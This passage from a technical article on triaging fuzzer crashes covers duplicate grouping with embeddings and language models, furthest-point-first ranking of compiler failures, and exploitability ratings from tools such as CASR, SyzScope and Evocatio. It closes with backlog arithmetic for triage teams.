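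The table shows the percentage of cases in which the correct group ranked first or in the top ten. TraceSim compares traces using a hand-written structure and tuned weights.

| Project | First, dedupT | First, TraceSim | Top ten, dedupT | Top ten, TraceSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetBeans | 68 | 62 | 92 | 86 |
| Eclipse | 72 | 69 | 90 | 86 |
| Gnome | 68 | 64 | 84 | 82 |
| Ubuntu | 74 | 69 | 87 | 82 |

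The improvement over TraceSim depends on training the embedding model. Al Mamun and colleagues also report the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the correct group comes first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on. On NetBeans, dedupT scored 0.77 with the trained embedding model and 0.69 with the untrained one, while TraceSim scored 0.70.

How the tool prepares the text matters about as much. Removing class and method names from the frames raised the score on Eclipse from 0.68 to 0.79 but lowered it on NetBeans from 0.77 to 0.73. A team needs its own labelled crashes to find out which version works, and these don't exist for a program that nobody has fuzzed before.

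One of the researchers also used both tools to look for duplicates of 100 Eclipse reports, without knowing which tool had produced each ranking. They confirmed the correct group for 89 reports in 120 minutes with dedupT, and for 77 in 172 minutes with TraceSim. They accepted the wrong group, according to the labels, four times with dedupT and seven times with TraceSim. Some of these labels may be wrong, but in a fuzzing campaign, each real mistake could hide a bug.

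### Models that decide on duplicates

A language model can also compare crash reports directly to identify those that share a bug. Al Mamun and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reorder the 20 reports whose OpenAI embeddings were closest to that of a new report. On Ubuntu's reports, it ranked the correct group first 43 per cent of the time and took about 30 seconds per report, compared with 74 per cent and two seconds for dedupT.

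This is weak evidence against such judges, because GPT-4o could only choose among the 20 reports that the search had found, and the search seems to have been faulty. The search alone never put the correct group first, but the same embeddings did so 64 per cent of the time when combined with dedupT's classifier.

*Automatic, Expressive, and Scalable Fuzzing with Stitching* (Green, Brown and Le Goues, 2026) describes STITCH, a system that tests software libraries by combining calls to their functions. A triage agent reads the crashes, keeps a history of its reports and marks a crash as a duplicate if it finds the same root cause in that history. STITCH ran on 1,365 open-source projects and found 131 new bugs, 73 of which developers have fixed.

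In a separate test on 33 benchmarks, 70 per cent of the bugs STITCH reported were real, compared with 12 per cent for the next-best tool based on language models. These figures don't show how many real bugs the agent wrongly dismissed as duplicates. To estimate that, someone would have to rerun the dismissed crashes after the bugs were fixed.

*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* uses fixed crash signatures instead. It runs each input three times and counts the crash only if all three runs produce the same signature. Benchmark scores are only comparable if the same crash gets the same verdict every time, and a model used as a judge may give different verdicts on the same crash.

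### Cost, model changes and leaked labels

Embedding crash reports takes little computation compared with root-cause analysis. Herter and colleagues processed all 327,000 crashes in under ten hours with OpenAI's service, and in about 40 minutes with either of two models on their own server with a powerful graphics processor. Igor's fuzzing phase would take about 82,000 CPU-hours for the same number of inputs. GPTrace also stores each vector and reuses it when the same text reappears.

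Embedding-based clustering has to be rerun when new crashes arrive, and this can move old crashes to different groups, which doesn't happen with hash buckets. A team that assigns groups to engineers should therefore record which inputs each group contained when it was assigned.

Changing the embedding model has a similar effect. The average F-measure was 94 per cent with OpenAI's model, 94 with NVIDIA's NV-Embed-v2 and 92 with a smaller model, stella_en_1.5B_v5. Results for individual programs varied more. For pdftotext, which has two bugs, the three models led to two, four and one clusters respectively. Vectors from different models can't be compared, so a team that switches models has to recompute all of them. OpenAI could also withdraw its model, whereas a team can keep a copy of a model it runs itself. To make a grouping repeatable, the team should save the prepared texts, the vectors,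 the exact model version and the chosen threshold.

Tests of these tools can also leak the correct answers. In the labelled collection, the crashing inputs for each bug are in a folder named after that bug, and file names sometimes appear in stack traces. A language model could then group crashes by the label instead of the failure. Herter and colleagues prevented this by moving the files out of these folders and giving them generic names.

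Renaming files doesn't remove what a model learned in training. The test programs are well known, and Herter and colleagues warn that the models have probably seen information about them, which could make the results better than they would be for unfamiliar software. A team can check for this effect by testing the tool on old bugs in its own private code.

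## Ordering failures so that different bugs come first

Clusters have no natural order. GPTrace sorted xmllint's crashes into 22 clusters, and someone with time to read only ten crashes would have to guess which clusters to open. *Taming Compiler Fuzzers* (Chen, Groce and colleagues, 2013) proposes a ranked list in which failures from different bugs come first. If a campaign found N bugs, each of the first N entries in an ideal list would show a different one, so a reader who stopped early would have seen no duplicates. The paper calls the task of producing such a list the fuzzer taming problem.

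Their targets were GCC, a C compiler, and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in Firefox. The inputs in such a campaign are programs. Some crash the compiler, and others trigger wrong-code bugs, where the compiler finishes normally but produces a program that gives the wrong result. Chen and colleagues detected wrong-code bugs by running the same input through other compilers and comparing the results. These bugs leave no stack trace or sanitizer report, so a tool has nothing to hash or embed.

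### Furthest point first

The method, furthest-point-first (FPF) ordering, needs a distance d between any two failures. It starts with an arbitrary failure, then repeatedly adds the one that is least similar to anything already on the list:

```
next failure = the unlisted x with the largest value of:  min over listed y of d(x, y)
```

Suppose six failures lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 30. One bug caused the first three, a second caused the next two, and a third caused the last. The list starts with the failure at 0. The table shows how far each remaining failure is from the nearest one already on the list.

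| Failure | List: 0 | List: 0, 30 | List: 0, 30, 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | **2** |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 11 | 11 | **11** | listed |
| 30 | **30** | listed | listed |

FPF picks 30, then 11, then 2, so the first three failures read (0, 30 and 11) cover all three bugs. Three random picks would cover them only 30 per cent of the time. The distance from each new pick to the nearest earlier one falls from 30 to 11 to 2, and a sharp drop like the last one suggests that only near-copies remain.

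The same procedure can move bugs that a team already knows about down the list, which matters because developers leave many bugs open for years. In *Fuzzers Need Taming*, Regehr reports that some users stopped using Csmith, a generator of random C programs, because it kept finding known bugs that nobody would fix soon.

To push known bugs down the list, the team puts labelled examples of them on it before the ranking starts. If the failures at 1 and 30 are known, the furthest remaining failure is the one at 11, which comes from the only new bug. In a test on SpiderMonkey, Chen and colleagues treated a random half of the 28 bugs as known and used up to five examples of each. Averaged over 100 such random choices, new bugs came earlier than in an FPF list made without the examples. However, a new bug that resembles a known one may also move down.

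### Choosing a distance

Failures from one compiler bug may share a rare data type, while those from another may only share a large number of variables. Chen and colleagues therefore tried many distances, alone and in combination. The main ones were:

- **Edit distance:** the number of characters to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, usually divided by the length of the longer text. Changing `a = b + 1;` to `a = b - 1;` takes one edit in ten characters, so the distance is 0.1. They applied this to the inputs and to the error text.
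- **Token counts:** how often each word or symbol appears in the input or the error text.
- **Functions covered:** how often the compiler executed each of its own functions while processing the input.

They multiplied each item's share of the total count by log(number of failures / number of failures containing the item), then treated the results as coordinates and measured the straight-line distance between failures. An item that appears in every failure gets a weight of log 1 = 0, so it has no effect on the distance.

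### Why they shrank the inputs first

Csmith's programs often exceed 100 kilobytes, and most of that code has nothing to do with the bug. Chen and colleagues shrank each program with C-Reduce, a minimizing tool for C programs. C-Reduce also simplifies names, constants and data types, so inputs that looked different can become identical. Shrinking the 2,501 inputs that crashed GCC left 704 different ones, with an average length of 128 bytes. Shrinking the 1,298 wrong-code failures removed only 23 duplicates.

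Shrinking the inputs also makes the distances between them more informative. Without shrinking, a reader using even the best distance measure had to read 2,276 of the 2,603 SpiderMonkey inputs to see every bug.

However, shrinking an input may make it trigger a different bug, which Chen and colleagues call bug slippage. It affected 23 per cent of the SpiderMonkey inputs but only 16 of the 3,799 GCC inputs. They suspect that SpiderMonkey had so many bugs in basic features that the search for a smaller input often ran into another one. Igor reduces this risk by requiring the smaller input to crash at the same location, but a wrong-code failure has no crash location. Slippage is another reason to keep the original inputs and rerun them after each fix.

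### How much faster readers find the bugs

The 3,799 C inputs triggered 46 bugs, and the 2,603 JavaScript inputs triggered 28. The table shows the results for the distance measure whose ordering reached every bug soonest.

| | GCC crashes | GCC wrong code | SpiderMonkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs before shrinking | 2,501 | 1,298 | 2,603 |
| Different inputs after shrinking | 704 | 1,275 | 1,749 |
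| Bugs | 11 | 35 | 28 |
| Best distance | Edit distance, input and error text | Functions covered | Edit distance, input and error text |
| Speed-up over random order | 32 times | 2.6 times | 4.6 times |

The speed-up compares how many shrunken inputs someone reads before seeing every bug at least once in FPF order with the average over 10,000 random orders. For GCC crashes, that takes 15 inputs in FPF order and 491 in random order. For wrong code, it takes 460 and 1,204. These counts leave out the computing time for shrinking and ranking, and the time a person needs to understand each failure. The random orders also use the shrunken inputs without exact repeats, so the speed-up doesn't include the benefit of removing those repeats.

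Random order is a weak baseline for the GCC crashes. The 11 bugs produced 11 different error messages, and only two of them came from more than one bug. Someone who opened one input per message would have read 11 inputs and seen at least nine bugs. Chen and colleagues also picked the best distance after seeing the labels, which a team with new failures can't do. The choice mattered little for the crashes, where every bug appeared within 90 readings with 58 of the 63 distances. It mattered more for wrong code, where the other distances required up to 934 readings.

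The number of inputs someone must read to see every bug is also of limited practical use, because a reader doesn't know how many bugs there are. Regehr expects people to read perhaps 10 or 15 inputs. The first 15 in the SpiderMonkey list show 11 bugs, compared with about five for 15 random inputs. This roughly twofold advantage is a better guide to what a team would gain.

### Noise and misleading distances

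FPF selects outliers by design. Regehr argues that this suits fuzzing, where many bugs have only one or a few failing inputs. But a failure can also be unusual because its error text is garbled or its input didn't shrink properly. If the line above had a seventh failure at position 200, a damaged copy of the one at 0, FPF would list it second. One such failure means one extra reading, but twenty that also differ from each other could fill the part of the list that anyone reads.

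A distance can also measure something unrelated to the bug. When Chen and colleagues based the distance only on the output of Valgrind, a tool that checks memory accesses, their ordering of GCC crashes was worse than random. Most of those crashes produced no Valgrind output.

*Silent Compiler Bug De-duplication via Three-Dimensional Analysis* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example for the distance based on functions covered. Two short C programs trigger the same GCC bug, but the compiler executes 3,427 functions for one and 4,331 for the other, probably because the second program also contains a loop. FPF would therefore treat them as different. Both programs contain a line that gives a variable of a certain type its initial value, and removing this value makes both failures disappear.

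### D3 and other distances for wrong-code bugs

Yang and colleagues built D3 to find such shared causes. It still orders failures by FPF, but it calculates the distance from three kinds of evidence:

1. **The input.** D3 shrinks the program, makes many single changes to it and records which ones stop the failure.
2. **The optimizations.** These are the steps by which a compiler makes programs faster. D3 switches them off in groups until it finds a minimal set that still triggers the failure.
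3. **The compiler's own code.** D3 gives each statement that the compiler executed a score of 1/√(1 + p), where p is the number of passing tests that also execute it. A statement that no passing test executes scores 1, and one that 99 of them execute scores 0.1. Each function gets the highest score of any of its statements.

D3 weights the three distances so that, on average, the compiler's code contributes half of the total and the other two a quarter each. Yang and colleagues tested it on 2,024 failures from 62 wrong-code bugs. They scored each list by plotting bugs seen against failures read and dividing the area under the curve by the area for an ideal list. Over the first 20 per cent of each list, D3 averaged 0.86, compared with 0.72 for an ordering based on functions covered.

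*On the Feasibility of Deduplicating Compiler Bugs with Bisection* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses simpler evidence. Its tool, BugLens, searches the compiler's version history for the change that first made each input fail. The distance between two failures is the time in seconds between their changes, plus a number between 0 and 1 for how much their minimal sets of optimizations differ. The optimizations therefore matter mainly when two failures have the same change.

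The table shows how many readings each method needed on 1,235 of Chen and colleagues' wrong-code inputs, which Zhou and colleagues assign to 29 bugs.

| Bugs seen | Functions covered | D3 | BugLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 37 | 25 | 24 |
| 25 | 126 | 91 | 84 |
| 28 | 302 | 133 | 128 |
| 29 | 490 | 453 | 176 |

BugLens needed 61 per cent fewer readings than D3 to show all 29 bugs, but the two were nearly equal up to the 28th. BugLens still has the advantage of needing no analysis of the compiler's code and less shrinking. On the original, unshrunken inputs, its first 100 entries showed 21 bugs, compared with 10 for a random order. Zhou and colleagues therefore advise teams to rank first and shrink only the inputs they plan to report, since shrinking one Csmith program can take hours. Chen and colleagues had advised against ranking unshrunken inputs, but they had not tried the distance BugLens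 uses. BugLens only works for bugs that some earlier version of the compiler didn't have.

In *Using mutants to help developers distinguish and debug (compiler) faults*, Holmes and Groce define the distance between two failures as the number of small program changes that stop only one of them, divided by the number that stop at least one. If changes A and B stop one failure and A, C and D stop another, the distance is 3/4. On SpiderMonkey, the first 12 failures in the resulting order all showed different bugs. Someone who stopped after reading ten failures in a row without finding a new bug would have seen 19 bugs, compared with 17 using the best distance from 2013. Holmes and Groce had to test more than 10,000 altered versions of SpiderMonkey to get this modest gain.

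*Taming a Fuzzer Using Delta Debugging Trails*, by Pei, Christi and colleagues, also compares the intermediate inputs that shrinking produces. The added comparison placed more bugs early in the SpiderMonkey list but fewer later on, which suits someone who reads only the beginning. *De-duplicating Silent Compiler Bugs via Deep Semantic Representation*, by Chen, Fan and colleagues (2025), trains a model to tell failing programs from passing ones and extracts the features the model relies on. This method does not use the compiler's internals, but its reported results are competitive with those of methods that do.

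### When to rank and when to cluster

Chen and colleagues also compared FPF with clustering, using the X-means algorithm and reading the most central input of each cluster. Even the best clustering missed at least 15 of the 35 wrong-code bugs and at least three of SpiderMonkey's 28. It was also slower, taking 1,046 seconds to FPF's four when the wrong-code inputs were compared by the functions they covered. Chen and colleagues suspect that X-means works poorly when many bugs have only one input each. Regehr concedes that another clustering algorithm might do better. GPTrace, for example, allows groups of one crash, but Herter and colleagues didn't compare it with FPF.

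Ranking is better when people can read only a small fraction of the failures and want to see as many bugs as possible, especially if the failures have no stack traces. Clustering is better when a manager has to assign all of a bug's failures to one engineer, or when an engineer wants to know which failures to rerun after a fix. Neither is necessary if every bug has its own error message, or if the team can fix each bug quickly and run the fuzzer again.

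A team can also combine clustering with FPF by clustering the failures, taking one from each cluster and putting these in FPF order. This would give the reader of xmllint's 22 clusters a place to start. Or the team can stop FPF after a chosen number of entries and assign every other failure to the nearest entry, which turns the list into clusters. In both cases, the order reflects only how different the failures are, so a harmless bug can come before a dangerous one.

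## Ranking crashes by exploitability

Many teams rank crashes by exploitability, the likelihood that an attacker could use the bug to take control of the program or steal data. Tools estimate this quickly from a few facts about the moment of failure, without anyone needing to understand the code. But the estimate describes only one crash, and another input that triggers the same bug may do more damage.

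### How rules turn a crash into a class

How exploitable a crash is depends mostly on whether the program was reading or writing, how far outside the permitted memory it went, and whether an attacker can choose the address or the data. Tools usually rate invalid writes above invalid reads because a write can change data that the program relies on, while a read may crash the program or reveal data.

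One of the first rating tools was !exploitable, a command for Microsoft's Windows debugger. It grew out of the fuzzing of Windows Vista, which took 14 months and more than 350 million runs. The tool sorts crashes into four classes, from "exploitable" down to "not likely exploitable", with "unknown" ranked above the lowest. Manès and colleagues give the example of a crash on an illegal instruction, which the tool rates "exploitable" because an attacker may have diverted the program to that point.

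Microsoft's !exploitable tool makes assumptions about how much an attacker controls instead of checking. For example, according to *The History of the !exploitable Crash Analyzer* (2009), if copying memory causes a crash, the tool assumes that the attacker controls the source, destination and length. Its developers knew this would rate some crashes too high and accepted the error. The assumption suits fuzzing, where the bad data arrives the same way an attacker would send it. It is less reliable for a crash on a user's computer, where the data may have come from somewhere an attacker can't reach.

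CERT, a security group that had built its own fuzzer, found no such tool for Linux and wrote a plugin for the GDB debugger. The plugin compares a crash with an ordered list of rules and reports the most severe match. In an example on Red Hat Bugzilla, a program crashed while writing near address zero. The crash matched rule 14 of 21, for writes near zero, and rule 20, for bad accesses in general. The plugin used rule 14 and rated the crash PROBABLY_EXPLOITABLE, with a note that it could be a simple null-pointer error. Foote (2015) warns in the documentation that the plugin has not been exhaustively tested, and advises users to read the rules and change them where necessary.

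CASR, from ISP RAS, has 75 crash classes, listed with their ratings in the source code of *libcasr 2.13.1*. It rates an illegal instruction PROBABLY_EXPLOITABLE, one level below !exploitable's rating, so a team shouldn't mix ratings from different tools in one list.

### Two crashes rated by hand

The eleven-line program from the first section reads one byte past a four-byte block. Suppose a second version has the same faulty loop but stores a zero in each element instead of printing it. CASR's rules rate the two crashes as follows:

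| | Original program | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Error type in the ASan report | `heap-buffer-overflow` | `heap-buffer-overflow` |
| Access | `READ of size 1` | `WRITE of size 1` |
| Position | 0 bytes after the block | 0 bytes after the block |
| CASR class | `heap-buffer-overflow(read)` | `heap-buffer-overflow(write)` |
| Rating | NOT_EXPLOITABLE | EXPLOITABLE |

Changing one word in the report moves the crash from the lowest rating to the highest. The rule considers neither the distance from the block nor the attacker's influence. In the second version, the loop always writes the same value to the same byte, so an attacker would have little to exploit.

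The mruby crash from the section on root causes shows the opposite error. CASR rates reads near address zero as NOT_EXPLOITABLE because they are often simple null-pointer errors, and mruby's crash was a read at address 32. But that address was the length of a text, so a longer text would have produced a different address, which the rating doesn't reflect.

The rating also depends on what detected the error. CASR rates a crash NOT_EXPLOITABLE if ASan catches the program releasing the same memory twice, but PROBABLY_EXPLOITABLE if the program's memory allocator detects a problem and aborts. A detector may also miss a crash. *UNIFUZZ* (2020), a platform for comparing fuzzers, reports that only 61.1 per cent of 329,857 crashing inputs were confirmed by both ASan and GDB. GDB alone confirmed another 14.5 per cent, including arithmetic errors that ASan didn't report.

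### How much the attacker controls

Even two bad writes of the same type can differ greatly. Lacombe and Bardin (2025), in *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization*, describe a program that copies a message into a 256-byte buffer and has two bugs in how it calculates the length:

- With the first bug, the length is always within 40 of 2^64, the limit for a 64-bit number. The program tries to overwrite almost all addressable memory and always crashes.
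- With the second, the length is between 257 and 296. The attacker can overwrite up to 40 bytes behind the buffer with data of their choice, which makes this bug much easier to exploit.

A tool that looks only at the error type can't determine which of the two bugs to fix first. Taint tracking, which marks data from the input and follows it through the program, doesn't help either, because the input affects the length in both cases. Counting the possible lengths also fails, since each bug has 40.

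Lacombe and Bardin instead calculate which values an attacker can give the length, position and content of a bad memory access, then weight dangerous values more heavily. Their tool distinguished two vulnerabilities in the boot program U-Boot that other methods had rated alike, and exposed a mistake in a human assessment of a third. However, it analyses only the path that a single crashing input takes.

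### Why one crash is weak evidence about a bug

Because ASan stops a program at the first bad access, a harmless-looking read can hide a dangerous write that would have followed. Fuzzers also discard crashes that follow a familiar path, even if the discarded input would have written more bytes or reached a different object.

ASan's report of CVE-2021-3156, a bug in the Linux tool sudo, greatly understates how far the program can write past the end of a buffer. The program copies text one byte at a time, and ASan stops it at the first byte outside the buffer, so it reports an overflow of length one. *Evocatio* (Jiang, Gan and colleagues, 2022) let the program continue, varied the input, and found 694 different write sizes, up to about a thousand bytes.

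### Stronger effects of Linux kernel bugs

*SyzScope* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2021) searched for such hidden effects in bugs from syzbot, a service that continuously fuzzes the Linux kernel. It classed an effect as high-risk if the kernel wrote to memory it shouldn't, released memory wrongly, or called a function through an address that an attacker might have changed. It classed everything else as low-risk, including bad reads and failed internal checks.

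They started with 1,170 bugs that had only low-risk reports. If a fixed bug had several reports and one already showed a high-risk effect, they left it out. For the rest, the search had up to three stages:

1. Fuzz around the crashing input for up to three hours, letting the kernel continue after the first error.
2. Search the code for dangerous operations that the kernel might reach after the error, for up to an hour.
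3. Use symbolic execution, which treats selected data as unknowns and solves for values that lead to a given point, to check for up to four hours whether the kernel can reach them.

They skipped the first stage for bugs without a fix, because the fuzzer might find a different bug, and only a patch could show whether a new effect was caused by the original bug.

The search found high-risk effects for 183 bugs, of which 173 allowed a bad write. The results varied greatly with the original report:

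| Original report | Bugs | High-risk effect found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read outside a block or after its release | 287 | 137 | 48% |
| Invalid pointer, or a failed check marked BUG | 298 | 21 | 7% |
| Message marked WARNING or INFO | 585 | 25 | 4% |
| All | 1,170 | 183 | 16% |

A rule that puts every bad read last would therefore have been wrong about nearly half of these kernel bugs. The share may be higher, since the search had a time limit and open bugs went through only two stages. However, a high-risk effect doesn't prove that an attack would work. Zou and colleagues examined a few cases by hand and demonstrated control over the kernel in three.

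Ratings also seem to influence how soon developers fix a bug. On syzbot, out-of-bounds writes took an average of 29 days to fix, while out-of-bounds reads took 89. Use-after-free writes took 37 days and use-after-free reads took 63. Other differences between these bugs may explain part of the gap, but a mislabeled bug could easily wait months for a fix.

The delay can continue after a bug is fixed. Syzbot reported CVE-2019-2215, and kernel developers fixed it within 52 days. The fix took over a year to reach Android because nobody had recognised how serious the bug was. Google learned how serious it was only after attackers had begun to exploit it.

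### Stronger effects and incomplete fixes

Evocatio performs a similar search on ordinary programs. While AFL's crash mode looks for new paths through the code, Evocatio's fuzzer keeps an input if it changes what the bug can do: the type of error, whether the program reads or writes, how many bytes are involved, or which object is affected and where. To save time, it first tests which input bytes influence these properties. It lets the program run past the first error but stops exploring when the bad access reaches a new data structure, since it may then have found a different bug.

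Jiang, Gan and colleagues tested it on 38 bugs in eight open-source programs, running it five times on each bug for eight hours at a time. It found about ten times as many distinct effects as the crash mode of AFL++. Ten bugs whose original inputs only caused a bad read turned out to allow a bad write. About half of the 38 bugs also produced a new type of error (the paper gives both 19 and 18 as the number). The team spent another eight hours on average checking the effects by hand.

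The new inputs also exposed incomplete fixes. For 16 of the bugs, the team could identify a single code change meant to fix the bug. All 16 changes stopped the original crashing input, but seven failed against inputs from Evocatio. One of those seven bugs, in the Flash library libming, remained for almost four years after its supposed fix. AFL++'s crash mode would have exposed only the libming failure. Stopping a single crashing input is therefore weak evidence that a patch has removed the bug, which also matters for anyone who uses patches to label crashes.

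Evocatio turns its findings into a score from 0 to 10 and compares it with CVSS, the standard severity scale that analysts fill in by hand. The two scores put about half of the bugs at the same risk level. One libtiff bug scored 4.9 on Evocatio's scale and 8.8 on CVSS, with a note about a possible "other unspecified impact". Evocatio found only a small write with little choice of address. Neither score can be treated as correct, because Evocatio's search could have missed the unspecified impact.

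### How accurate the ratings are

The kernel study measured ratings that are too low, while *Chaff Bugs* (2018) provides a test for ratings that are too high. The researchers added decoy bugs to programs to waste attackers' time, with limits meant to make the bugs unexploitable. They then fuzzed the programs and ran CERT's plugin on the crashes, and the plugin rated all the decoy heap overflows EXPLOITABLE. These bugs were designed to look dangerous, so the result doesn't give an error rate for real software, but it shows that the top class can contain many harmless bugs.

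Researchers sometimes overlook the difference between a crash that is rated exploitable and one that someone has exploited. *Evolutionary Mutation-based Fuzzing as Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) reports that a new fuzzer found four more "exploitable vulnerabilities" than AFL. The count consists of crashes that the plugin rated EXPLOITABLE or PROBABLY_EXPLOITABLE, whether or not anyone has exploited them.

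Learned classifiers replace hand-written rules with patterns from earlier crashes. Tripathi, Grieco and Rawat, in *Exniffer*, use memory dumps and the processor's record of recent jumps. Another classifier, CRScope, sorts crashes in JavaScript engines, where bugs often depend on the engine's internal logic. *An Empirical Study of Prioritizing JavaScript Engine Crashes via Machine Learning* reports these results on 766 crashes:

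| Engine | Area under the curve | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Chakra | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| V8 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| SpiderMonkey | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The area under the curve is the chance that the classifier ranks a random security bug above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Precision is the share of crashes flagged as security bugs that had that label. CRScope did better than CERT's plugin and ASan. Its labels come from the engine vendors' verdicts, so it learns to predict what a vendor would decide, including the vendor's mistakes.

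*Assisting Vulnerability Detection by Prioritizing Crashes with Incremental Learning* describes a classifier that uses short sequences from a program's run. On 4,392 exploitable crashes and 33,934 others, it reached an F1-score of 95 per cent. The F1-score combines precision with recall, the share of exploitable crashes found. If both were 95 per cent, the classifier would miss about 220 exploitable crashes, which would matter most if they came from rare bugs.

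All such scores depend on labels that are less reliable for harmless bugs than for dangerous ones. A working exploit proves that a bug is exploitable, but the lack of one may only mean that nobody tried hard enough. *Expected Exploitability* (Suciu, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) points out that wrong "not exploitable" labels bias classifiers, and proposes a score, updated over time, for how likely someone is to develop a working exploit. A classifier trained on wrong labels can look accurate if the test labels contain the same errors, and its mistakes will be among the bugs labelled "not exploitable", which people are least likely to check.

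### Ratings by language models

A language model can read the crash report and the source code and write a severity assessment, or it can act as an agent and try to find an input with a stronger effect. As with patches written by agents, the new input is easier to check than a written explanation, because a sanitizer can confirm that it causes an invalid write.

Tests of how well models find bugs don't necessarily measure either ability. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1*, from August 2026, accepts a crash as valid, regardless of severity, if the fault lies outside the test program and the run produces some output. Of its 45 memory-safety challenges, 23 involve out-of-bounds reads, which CASR puts in its lowest class. A team that sorted a model's findings by CASR's ratings would review many of them last.

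To test a model's ratings, experts should rate a sample of the bugs without seeing the model's ratings, and the team should report agreement separately for each class. Suppose 10 of 100 bugs are serious and a model calls all 100 minor. It agrees with the experts on 90 per cent of the bugs but misses all 10 serious ones. The sample therefore needs to include enough bugs the model rated minor to reveal such errors.

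If agents can search for stronger effects with little effort, crashes rated "probably not exploitable" no longer have to wait until everything else is done. A team could give those crashes to agents, starting with bad reads, while people read the top of the list. A confirmed write would raise a crash's priority. A failed search shouldn't lower it because, as Lacombe and Bardin point out about tools that generate exploits automatically, the bug may need an approach the tool doesn't support.

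### Rank first or fix everything

Developers who can't fix every bug have to choose which to fix first, and any useful information about severity is better than taking reports in order of arrival. Zou and colleagues found that syzbot reported a new kernel bug in less than 0.4 days on average, while a fix took 51 days. Many developers work in parallel, so this gap doesn't by itself create a backlog, but the backlog has grown. Lacombe and Bardin counted 1,561 open bugs in December 2024, the oldest more than seven years old. A severity rating also helps those who maintain other versions of the code decide which fixes they need urgently, as the Android case shows.

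The case for fixing every memory error is that rating one accurately can take more work than repairing it. Adding a missing length check may take one line of code, while proving that nobody can exploit its absence may take an expert days. The rating could also become outdated when a new feature gives attackers access to the faulty code. Microsoft argued in 2009 that developers should fix any potential flaw they know about, even if other protections would block an attack.

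The disagreement is largely about costs. Suppose a team has 100 bugs, 10 of them serious, and each fix takes four hours:

| Time available | Fixes without ranking | Fixes if ranking takes one hour per bug |
|---|---|---|
| 400 hours | 100 | 75 |
| 200 hours | 50 | 25 |

With 400 hours, ranking by hand only prevents the team from fixing every bug. With 200 hours, fixing bugs in random order removes five serious ones on average, so ranking by hand is worthwhile if it puts more than five among the first 25. An automatic rating takes seconds, so the team can still make nearly 50 fixes and needs only a modest improvement over random order to benefit.

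The effort a real fix takes is harder to estimate. Seven of Evocatio's 16 patches were incomplete, so a one-line fix may need more testing than its size suggests. Still, the example supports a compromise. A team should use quick ratings whenever it has a backlog, and reserve slow analysis for cases where the result could change what it does next. If a developer already understands the flaw and can fix it safely, there is little reason to argue about its class.

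### Using a rating safely

A rating should be able to raise a bug's priority but never close its report. In practice, this means:

- **Rate several inputs for each bug.** Give the group the highest rating that any of its inputs receives, and update it when new crashes arrive.
- **Treat the lowest class as unknown.** Leave these bugs in the normal queue, and spend spare computing time searching for stronger effects. In the kernel study, bad reads were far more likely than warnings to hide one.
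- **Consider how people use the program.** CASR rates timeouts and excessive memory use NOT_EXPLOITABLE, but an attacker who can stop a hospital's server may not need to take control of it.
- **Record where the rating came from.** Save the tool's version, the build, the sanitizer report and the input, so that someone can repeat the rating later.
- **Test the fix on more than the original input.** When rerunning the group, include any stronger variants that a search has found.

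## How much triage people can do

Grouping failures shortens the list, and rating and ordering them puts the urgent ones first, but people still have to work through the list. If new groups arrive faster than a team can judge and fix them, the backlog grows whatever tools the team uses.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

In the comparison of grouping tools above, the same 50 bugs ended up in 1,213 groups with Crashwalk and in 75 with GPTrace. Suppose an engineer takes 30 minutes to judge a group and four hours to fix a bug, and has 20 hours a week for this work:

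| | Crashwalk | GPTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1,213 | 75 |
| Hours to judge them | 606.5 | 37.5 |
| Hours to fix 50 bugs | 200 | 200 |
| Total hours | 806.5 | 237.5 |
| Weeks | 40 | 12 |

GPTrace leaves 16 times fewer groups, but the whole job is only 3.4 times shorter because fixing the 50 bugs takes the same time either way. A grouping tool can reduce that time only by causing some bugs to be missed.

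In a campaign that never stops, the weekly rates matter more than the totals:

```
hours needed per week = groups per week × (hours to judge + share that are new bugs × hours to fix)
```

Suppose 30 groups arrive each week and two thirds of them are new bugs, the same share as among GPTrace's 75 groups. A group then takes 0.5 + ⅔ × 4 = 3.17 hours on average, and the team needs 95 hours a week. If it has only 80 hours, it falls behind by almost five groups a week. The table shows what would help.

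| Change | Groups finished per week | Growth of the backlog per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 246 |
| Judging takes 15 minutes instead of 30 | 27.4 | 134 |
| Judging takes no time at all | 30 | 0 |
| Fixing takes three hours instead of four | 32 | None |

Even with a perfect triage tool, this team could only just keep up. The last row leaves a little slack, but groups don't arrive evenly. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with the team as one worker and random arrivals and working times, a team with this much slack would have about 15 groups waiting or in progress on average.

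### What a person does with one group

For each group, someone has to reproduce the failure, check whether it is already known, find the code's owner, rate the bug, report it and later verify the fix. Syzbot, Google's service for fuzzing the Linux kernel, automates parts of all six steps:

| Step | What syzbot does |
|---|---|
| Reproduce | Looks for a small program that triggers the crash, but doesn't always find one |
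| Check whether it is known | Adds similar-looking crashes to a bug that is still open |
| Find the owner | Tags the bug with the part of the kernel it belongs to |
| Rate | Separates low-priority bugs from the others |
| Report | Emails the kernel's mailing lists |
| Verify the fix | Runs the reproducer on a proposed patch, usually within an hour, and tracks the patch until all tested builds contain it |

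According to Google's *syzbot* documentation, the second and last steps depend on each other. While a bug is open, syzbot adds every similar-looking crash to it, so a different bug that looks the same gets no report of its own until the first bug closes, which can take a long time. On one snapshot of the syzbot dashboard, a networking bug had caused 423,169 crashes since its first report 913 days earlier. A fix existed, but two of the 29 tested builds still lacked it, and the latest crash was 20 minutes old.

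The same snapshot also seems to overcount bugs. Six entries about hung tasks, each naming a different function, list the same patch for a deadlock in the bcachefs file system, so they count as one bug under the one-fix rule.

Writing and reviewing the fix don't appear in the table because people still do most of that work. Bai, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 research projects and production systems for handling kernel bugs in *SoK: From Crash to Patch*. Finding bugs was the only stage that ran in production without a person. Most of the tools for later stages were either prototypes outside any live system or needed someone to approve their output.

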